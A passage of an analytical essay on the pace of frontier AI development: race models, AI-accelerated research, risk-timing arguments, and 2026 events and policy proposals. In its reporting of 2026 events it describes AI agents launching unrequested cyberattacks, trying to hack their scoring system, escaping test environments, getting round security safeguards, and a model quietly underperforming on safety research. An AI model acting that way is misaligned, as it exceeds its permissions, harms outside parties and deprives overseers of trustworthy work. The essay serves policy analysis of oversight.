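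Restricting chips doesn't always bring the outcome closer to the planner's choice. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each company more resources lowers the chance of doom when the number of companies is below a critical level, and raises it when the number is above that level. In the small version, doubling everyone's resources lowers the risk slightly with two companies, from 21.4 to 20.8 per cent, and raises it slightly with ten. The researchers suggest that mergers, credible promises to go slowly and a cautious public project could also help in some circumstances.

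### What a shock could change

If competition fully determined the pace, a warning shot would make no difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the best argument for this. In its model, a catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so the loss counts equally against racing and waiting and doesn't affect the choice between them. Convincing both sides that the danger is worse than they thought would therefore not change their decisions.

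The harm from doom doesn't cancel out if a company's caution makes its own victory safer. Suppose a shock convinces the three companies in the example that doom would mean a loss of 2 instead of 1. They still race, but the chance of doom falls from 25 to 18 per cent. A shock could do more if it led to a rule for the whole industry, as the 2008 crisis did for banks.

The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong model. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* compares the AI race to a nuclear standoff, in which neither side wants to strike first, but each would if it expected the other to. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of aligning the first AGI. The winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10, but if alignment fails, both sides lose 50. If the other side holds back, building AGI has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so holding back is better. If the other side builds it, holding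 back is worth −18 and joining the race −10, so racing is better.

With those payoffs, each side needs good evidence that the other has stopped. Inspections could provide it, and so could a disaster that visibly frightened both governments. The argument fails if both sides are confident enough that AGI can be aligned. If they put the chance above about 83 per cent, building AGI alone becomes worthwhile and the prisoner's dilemma returns, so believing that alignment is easy makes a race harder to stop.

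### How much AI is speeding up its own development

The other half of the claim is that growing compute drives progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) complicates this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

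The figure is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because the evidence might help rivals. But even without an exact figure, it is clear that faster progress gives governments less time to respond. After Lehman Brothers collapsed, regulators took about eight months to tell banks how much money to raise. If the pace of AI progress doubled, eight months would bring as much progress as 16 months did before.

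METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, warned in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) drew a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems.

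Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating with no new chips and no new human researchers. AI systems would have to take over more kinds of research task, or the remaining human work would hold back progress. They would also have to get more work out of each chip, or the fixed number of chips would be spread too thinly across the tasks.

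For each requirement, Tadepalli estimates how many doublings of progress come from doubling all the research done so far. The acceleration sustains itself only if both numbers are above one. He estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both requirements are met in 49 per cent of his simulations. The true chance may be lower, because his model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments.

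So the idea that growing compute sets the pace is roughly right if efficiency falls short, but otherwise increasingly wrong. In either case, companies choose what their AI researchers work on. Anthropic used 12 per cent of its research compute for AI-driven research in July 2026, and that compute didn't have to go mainly to capability, however strong the commercial reasons were.

### Whether safety research needs the frontier

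Since 2023, Anthropic has justified building capable models by arguing that safety research needs them. Some dangers, such as a model deceiving its testers, may appear only in very capable systems. Some safety methods, such as having one model criticise another's answers, work only when the models are good enough at the task. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add, on behalf of the view they oppose, that researchers who study weaker systems often can't tell whether their results will hold for stronger ones. If so, slowing AI down also slows alignment research, so the extra time achieves less than it seems to.

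The history of the field partly supports this argument. OpenAI's superalignment team needed GPT-4 for its study of a weak model supervising a stronger one. But Christiano and his colleagues developed training from human feedback using simulated robots and simple games, five years before OpenAI published its results with GPT-3. Researchers could invent the method with weak systems, though they couldn't use those systems to find out how well it would work on a language model used by millions of people.

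Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that progress should be faster. Safety researchers need both access to capable models and time to work on them. If a company releases a new generation every six months instead of every 12, researchers have half as long to study its best model before it is out of date. Anthropic's argument is equally consistent with reaching the frontier and then moving more slowly, which is part of the case for pacing.

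A safety-minded company's effect on the race also depends on how it behaves at the frontier. In the illustrative race, a fourth company that acts like the other three raises the chance of doom from 25 to 27 per cent. If it commits to putting only 10 per cent of its resources into speed, the chance falls to 23.5 per cent, even though it wins only about one race in nine. The benefit disappears if it puts more than about 20 per cent into speed. By this reasoning, Anthropic improves safety by being at the frontier only if it stays much more cautious than its rivals when they are close behind.

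### Handing safety research to AI systems

The more ambitious version of the claim is that AI systems will do most of the safety research. OpenAI's superalignment team planned for this, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that Google DeepMind's approach to safety also relies on future AI to improve human oversight or even replace it. The idea is attractive because a field with too few trained people could run thousands of copies of a good researcher, and each generation of systems could help align the next.

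For this to help, AI has to speed up safety research more than it speeds up capability research. Suppose it doubles the pace of capability research but speeds up safety research by only half. Researchers then reach any given level of capability in half the time, having done a quarter less safety work than they would have without AI's help. If AI tripled the pace of safety research while still doubling that of capability research, they would have done 50% more.

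Safety research may benefit less than capability research. Most of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which are common in capability research because a team can measure whether a new training method improves a score. A proposed way of detecting deception is harder to check, particularly if the system proposing it might be deceptive. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Compute could make up for some of this if a company decides to assign a larger share of its AI researchers to the slower field.

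Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would undermine technical safety research and make it less likely to succeed in time. In their view, anyone who puts speed first is willing to give up some safety for it. They also list dangers that remain even if alignment research succeeds. A small group could use an obedient AGI to seize power, or AI could disrupt society faster than society can recover. People might also hand over more and more decisions to systems that each behave as intended, until they can no longer take back control. More capable research assistants would do little to reduce these dangers unless people used them to work on politics and institutions as well as alignment.

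### How speed could lower the total risk

Whether faster progress is safer depends on how risk accumulates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risks, which build up while the world remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come from a particular event. An asteroid strike is a state risk, while the creation of the first superintelligence is a step risk because the danger is concentrated around that event, however long people wait for it.

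Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with state risk. They assume that the yearly hazard, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. If technology advances at speed v, the world spends 1/v years at each level, so the total hazard is:

X = ∫ δ(A)/v dA

The chance of surviving is e^(−X), where X is the total hazard. Doubling the speed at every level halves the time spent there, and so halves X. If a dangerous period lasts 100 years with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the total hazard is 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent. If the world gets through the same technologies in 50 years, the chance falls to 4.9 per cent.

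This works only if the dangerous period ends. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 0.1 per cent a year for ever, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37 per cent and the chance of surviving 5,000 is below 1 per cent. Faster progress can't make that worse in the long run, and a permanent halt at a dangerous level of technology would make catastrophe certain eventually.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the period may end because people become willing to give up more for safety as they get richer. The hazard can then rise with new technology and later fall, even if every technology is dangerous in itself. In their model, growth is therefore beneficial partly because it brings strict regulation sooner. They say explicitly that their results don't support leaving AI unregulated.

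The gains from speed are modest in their own numerical example. Jumping ahead ten years, from a point where the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65 to 65.7 per cent. Hurrying through those ten years would cancel the benefit if it added more than about a 1.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks that rushing to develop superintelligence adds several percentage points of risk can accept the whole argument about state risk and still oppose going faster.

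### When risk comes from each step

If each new technology carries its own risk, arriving at it sooner doesn't help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover this case by making the yearly hazard proportional to v^ζ, where ζ measures how strongly it responds to speed. The time spent at each level is still 1/v, so the total hazard is proportional to v^(ζ − 1). Starting from the same 100 years at 0.1 per cent, doubling the pace has these effects:

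| ζ | Yearly hazard at double pace | Chance of catastrophe over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0: all risk comes from time | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 1: each step has a fixed risk | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 2: hurrying makes each step riskier | 0.4% | 18.1% |

The middle row is like Russian roulette, in which pulling the trigger faster changes when the player dies but not whether. Jones's models of AI risk work this way. The bottom row represents the usual objection to haste. A company that tests a model for three months instead of six may find fewer faults, and several companies releasing new systems at once may overwhelm the people monitoring them.

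A government that sees more danger should spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if the government responds ideally, speeding up can lower total risk even when ζ is somewhat above one. This is partly because some precautions cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses, for example, costs about the same whether two risky laboratories are working or ten. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the savings.

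Most people would expect AI to carry both kinds of risk. If so, the safest speed is somewhere between stopping and going as fast as possible. Suppose 100 steps of progress remain, today's pace is one step a year, and the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year. Suppose also that haste adds 0.4 per cent a year at today's pace, and that this part rises with the square of speed (ζ = 2). The total hazard over the 100 steps is then 0.1/v + 0.4v, where v is speed as a multiple of today's, and the safest speed is half of today's. If haste adds only 0.025 per cent a year at today's pace, the safest speed is twice today's.

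In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that rate can still be finite when haste makes experiments riskier. Whether it is above or below the current pace of AI is an empirical question, and nobody has good measurements of either hazard.

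### Speeding up only part of the system

The result about state risk also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous while separate safety measures improve at a fixed rate. The world has some chance of surviving forever if technology grows slowly enough for the safety measures to stay ahead, but that chance falls to zero in a version where technology grows faster and the safety measures improve at the same rate as before.

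Many people fear a similar situation with AI, because parliaments, courts and international negotiations don't speed up when AI companies do. Differential technological development responds to this problem, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that, for pandemics, it may lower risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything.

They usually assume that policy is ideal, and critics have attacked this assumption most. Carl Shulman objected to it in a previous version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that the paper treated safety policy as a single decision by the whole world, when competing countries and companies actually make the decisions. In the race model, for example, three companies acting separately accept a 25 per cent chance of doom, although all of them would be better off at 7 per cent.

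### Bostrom on when to launch

Nick Bostrom, who proposed differential technological development in 2002, has since made a different argument for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die without some great advance in medicine.

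Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone, launching it increases average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

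The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching, so it isn't a recommendation to accept that much risk. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. The best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future, or if they value an extra decade less when they already have centuries. The old and the sick do better with a shorter delay, because they may not live to benefit from a later launch.

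Bostrom's preferred strategy also supports part of Anthropic's case. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have the actual system to examine, then slow down as they use up the easier discoveries. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. During the pause, a company or government with AGI would have to leave it largely unused while rivals catch up, and the race model predicts that holding back will be hardest then. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

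Whether to delay launch depends largely on whose survival counts. Suppose launching today carries a 10 per cent risk, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by one percentage point. That isn't worth the wait for people alive today, who have about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any given year. For someone concerned only with humanity's survival, with a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, it is worth waiting about 22 years, until the risk is down to 1 per cent.

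Bostrom left that second perspective out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In a note to the online version, he explained that he had planned to analyse it but set it aside for length, and that the best timing overall would depend on factors he hadn't covered. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* does consider the risk to humanity and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational. It also finds that people who mainly value their own survival should accept more risk, so better safety methods might only persuade them to launch earlier.

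The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he mentions that he is 58 and worries about AI killing him before he reaches 65. He is older than most of the people in Bostrom's calculation, so by its logic he should be more impatient than they are. His view doesn't refute the calculation, but it shows that not everyone who stands to gain from an early launch wants to take the gamble, which a launch would impose on everyone.

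### When the split still matters

How research is divided between safety and capability would matter little if AI became safe without dedicated safety research. That could happen if building better models also produced every method needed to control them, or if growing wealth reliably led governments to regulate in time. The division would also matter little if no safety research could succeed, because then only stopping or slowing AI would help. The evidence doesn't strongly support any of these possibilities. Some safety properties do improve as models become more capable, but Ren and colleagues found that others, such as resistance to jailbreaks, have little to do with capability.

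If competition fixes the pace, the split matters more. Suppose AGI will arrive in five years whatever anyone does. Safety researchers then have five years, and the split affects how much they can do in that time. A donor who moves $10 million from capability to safety research also gives up very little, since the capability advance would have come at about the same time anyway. A company's position is harder, because moving resources to safety may make it lose the race, and its caution matters most if it wins.

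The need for capable models supports the same conclusion. If safety researchers can't work without them, somebody has to allocate chips, model access and AI research assistants to safety. A company that reaches the frontier without doing so gets none of the benefit it promised.

The speed of progress decides the outcome only if most of the danger comes from the passing of time and safety measures keep up with technology. If the danger comes mainly from each new step, the outcome depends on how much safety work people finish before taking it. If each of 100 steps carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, doubling the pace leaves the total risk at 9.5 per cent, while safety research that removed a fifth of the risk from each step would lower it to 7.7 per cent.

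## The 2026 turn towards slowing frontier research

In the autumn of 2026, several leaders of frontier AI companies began to argue that capability research should wait for safety research to catch up. They acted on this to some extent by pausing training, moving staff to safety work and letting outside evaluators into their offices. As of early December, no federal law required any of these measures.

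### From escaped agents to a White House accord

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the targets were unrelated to the agents' task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the system that scored its work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

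Other companies had milder incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to part of its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). Whatever OpenAI changed in August did not prevent another escape in September, when, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, an internal model got round its security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company then stopped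 training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It resumed frontier training without live internet access.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, between the two pauses. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported it within hours. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, and Washington then dismissed the idea as a hoax. According to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing doesn't mean stopping innovation.

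On 29 September President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
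- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The language about hacking follows directly from the summer's incidents. But the accord creates no legal duties, and none of its four layers limits the pace of research or sets a budget for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

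On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He outlined a federal law and announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) from November to January at the earliest.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Amodei still thinks that idea made little sense, because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how AI goes wrong. If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment before models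 reach critical levels of capability, he believes it could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's argument implies, on the logarithmic curve used earlier, that doubling safety research was worth very little in 2023 and is worth a lot now. He is probably right that six months with GPT-4 would not have shown researchers how a swarm of agents behaves. But he goes too far in dismissing the 2023 pause proposal, since Christiano and his colleagues had invented training from human feedback using much weaker systems. Amodei also wants more time for public debate about how society should use AI, which a pause in 2023 would have provided too.

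He gives two reasons for wanting to slow down now. One is that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems help build their successors. METR's November study of Anthropic later supported this, estimating that the speed of progress had roughly doubled.

The other reason is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worries about a swarm that is just as badly aligned but more capable. He thinks that within six to 12 months it might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urges every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own.

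Amodei's model for oversight is banking. He lists bioterrorism among the risks of AI, but neither reason draws on Covid-19 or any other pandemic. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had instead proposed that outside testers examine frontier models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and that the government have the power to block unsafe releases. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) summarises his argument at the time that regulation lagged about a year behind the technology. He was therefore already demanding stronger regulation when he added the call to slow down in September. Because faster progress and the incident came in the same few months, nobody can tell whether either would have been enough on its own.

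Gaining an extra year or two would require slowing progress considerably. If the critical level is the one at which a swarm could take over the internet, and it is 12 months away, gaining one more year means halving the speed of progress. If it is only six months away, gaining two years means cutting the speed to a fifth. On METR's estimate, though, halving the speed would only return Anthropic to roughly its pace of 2024 and 2025, which few people considered slow.

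### Three steps, of which one is under way

The September essay proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess training methods as well as finished models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to arrange, so they would need help from governments.
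- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, and deal with the problem of verifying them.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. It has since brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Coordination between companies has so far produced the accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

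None of these steps by itself moves money, chips or researchers to safety research. Evaluators could help bring about such a shift by checking whether a company had kept its promise, which nobody was in a position to do for OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge.

### Five principles for a law

The November essay turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

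| Principle | What a law would require | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Proposed |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | Proposed; the accord asks for voluntary outside audits |
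| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access at every frontier company | Under way at Anthropic |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help to improve the next one | Anthropic is trying 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security | Proposed |

Risk assessments, embedded evaluators and testing mainly add oversight, although a company that expects a test also has a reason to look for faults beforehand. The pacing rule would do the most to shift resources towards safety research. If a company can't train its next model until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough, it needs safety research to make money, and delaying that research becomes expensive.

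According to Johnson, Amodei considered pacing AI development either by limiting the compute used for AI research or by blocking training and deployment until safeguards catch up. He is open to both but prefers blocking, because it rewards companies for making AI safer. (Reserving a minimum share of compute for safety would also encourage safety work.) He suggests that a federal centre for AI standards could decide when companies have to pause.

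The centre would need good tests. Ren and colleagues criticised tests on which scores rise with general capability. If the centre used tests like these, a company could pass by training a stronger model, which is the opposite of what the rule is for.

OpenAI has endorsed something close to the pacing rule. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. It also proposes that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. A model with a perplexity of ten is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones, so a lower figure means a better model.

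Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, considered an evolving limit a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". His complaint has some merit, because such a limit can always be raised in time for the next model. Perplexity at least gives regulators a number to argue about, and bank regulators found it useful to have one. But perplexity measures capability, and a threshold rule also needs a measure of whether the safeguards are sufficient.

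### What Anthropic has changed

Anthropic's staff transfers are the clearest shift of resources. In recent months the company has moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that train and run its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Each transfer reduces capability research staff as well as adding to safety staff, so it changes the balance more than a new safety hire would.

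Some of these people will protect Anthropic's computers or catch users who try to misuse Claude, rather than study how to align stronger models. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Fixing them makes a model harder to steal but doesn't make it better aligned. Researchers also need chips, and repeating Anthropic's July measurement would show whether safety's share of research compute has risen above 6 per cent along with the number of people.

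Anthropic has also introduced several delays, not all of which slow capability research. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers. This protects the public, but the company can continue its research, and chips that would have served customers may become available for training. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a new model for a time, which does slow research if they would have used the model to build the next one.

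The six-week delay in pretraining slows capability research most directly. Amodei wrote that the delay was proactive, not a response to an incident. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He hopes pacing will provide at least one extra year, and six weeks is about a tenth of that. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January.

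The company's shares rose by 7 or 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the delay. The rise could have had other causes, but it is mild evidence against the assumption that shareholders will always object to caution.

### How much a waiting period would slow things down

Whenever Anthropic trains a model that goes beyond the existing frontier, it must now wait 14 days before using the model for capability research. Safety and security teams can use it immediately. This is the only proposal that gives safety research something capability research doesn't get, a two-week head start with the best research assistant available.

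A wait's effect on capability depends on how quickly one generation of models leads to the next. The table gives the largest effect a wait could have, because it assumes that capability research stops completely during the wait. In practice, people and older models would keep working, so the effect would be smaller.

| Time per generation without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
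|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8% longer | 50% longer |
| 90 days | 16% longer | 100% longer |
| 14 days | 100% longer | 640% longer |

Anthropic's two-week wait would therefore make little difference at close to today's pace. It would matter much more if AI systems could design and train their own successors in days. Amodei thinks AI systems could soon be able to build their successors without people, though that alone wouldn't mean they could do it so quickly. If every model has to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there can be at most 26 generations in a year, however fast the research goes, while a 90-day wait would allow at most four.

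Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributed the gap to pressure from investors and competition with other companies. This fits the race model in the previous section, in which an executive can sincerely want a rule that binds every company but slow down only a little without one. On this explanation, the 14-day wait serves mostly as a demonstration.

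### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says and agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. Anthropic was ahead in the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and Karpf thinks each of its proposals would benefit Anthropic. He also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf would rather see existing agencies act, and cites the argument of Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

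Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the government places them in banks and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and can ask them to leave. Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, he expects many of them to apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

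Amodei answers part of this in the second essay. He wants the law to require evaluators, and the government or licensed testers to have the power to block a model. He also argues that complying with the new rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free to pass stricter ones. A company seeking to write rules for its own convenience would be unlikely to ask for these things. However, they are still only proposals, and they don't solve the problem of pay.

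METR's study of Anthropic gives some evidence for each side. METR published a finding that could embarrass Anthropic, but the company decided which evidence the public could see. An evaluator with legal authority could at least have shown the redacted parts to a regulator.

### Whether careful engineering is enough

Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully companies train, inspect and restrain their models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. With the right choices, he thinks, it can be very small. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems, but he thinks the plan lacks a reason to believe that good practice and moderate caution will also be enough for superintelligence.

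This matters for Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a race to the top. The company adopts a safety practice, recruits people who like it, and asks them to tell the employers they turned down why they chose Anthropic. According to Amodei, other companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals both to copy its safety standards and to race towards superintelligence. That is a poor exchange if, as he believes, the standards are "still woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, and Amodei concedes that this would still work to some extent.

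Amodei answers that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That commitment depends on what evidence would change his mind, which an outsider can't easily tell. A law with thresholds would help even if Mowshowitz is right about the difficulty, because it would become a halt if nobody could show that the safeguards for the next level were good enough.

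### Losing to China, or stopping altogether

Many opponents of slowing down fear that China would overtake the United States. This fear is one of Amodei's own reasons for rejecting a full stop, but he argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can hold China back in other ways, above all with tighter export controls on chips. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Amodei about much else, thinks he is right about this.

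According to Parekh, Amodei puts the leading US companies no more than six to 12 months ahead of China in most cases. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. An extra year or two would use up all of it unless Chinese companies also slowed down. The full plan, unlike a slowdown of a few months, therefore depends on export controls working or on an agreement with China, and evaluators in San Francisco can't verify what a laboratory in Beijing is doing.

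Other critics think slowing down isn't nearly enough. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The magazine's main objection is that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists.

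Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the danger that an authoritarian state would develop powerful AI first, and the benefits of AI, which he expects to include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Supporters of a ban can accept all this and still disagree with him about whether anyone will know how to control a superintelligence in time. If alignment takes 20 years, a two-year delay would only postpone the disaster, but if it takes three, a ban would let many people die of diseases AI could have cured, for little gain in safety.

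The two sides are closer on recursive self-improvement. In November Casar called a narrower ban on it a priority for the next Congress, and Amodei describes his speed limit as a way to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. They still disagree about whether AI should help build better AI at all, but a long enough waiting period would be close to a ban in practice.

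### How far the warning worked

The Hugging Face incident did almost no harm, but it met most of the criteria people had earlier set for a warning shot. It was surprising, clearly the work of AI, and early enough to leave time to act. It also influenced people who had ignored less dramatic warnings. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed their own staff's safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking other organizations. After the attacks, OpenAI stopped some of its training, and the head of its strongest rival cited them as a reason for the whole industry to slow down.

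The effect on the pace of research has been much smaller. OpenAI's second pause followed a new breach and lasted 11 days. The company also launched a wide range of products meant to make AI more independent on the day of the accord. Google backed the accord, but on 29 November its AI laboratory credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic has delayed one training run by six weeks and says no incident caused the delay.

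The politics of AI may change more than they have so far, and the incident would be only one reason. Johnson describes a broad voter backlash in the November midterms against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority if his party won a majority, which it then did. But a bill would still have to get past a president who thinks the companies should police themselves.

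The incident partly worked as a warning to companies. It helped bring in outside evaluators and probably contributed to the transfer of staff at Anthropic, but it has not yet produced a binding rule or a general slowdown. The new Congress meets in January, when Anthropic may also begin its delayed training run. If rivals haven't adopted a waiting period by the time that model is finished, Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep its own, which Amodei has so far described only as an experiment.

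## Where extra safety compute should come from

Amodei's pacing rule would give companies a reason to do more safety research, but it leaves open how much compute that research should get and which other use should shrink to make room. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, has figures for both. The group is a nonprofit that predicted dire outcomes from AI in a 2025 report. In July 2026 it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). After more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter about pacing, it spent about a week working out how the United States could begin alone. It has four options:

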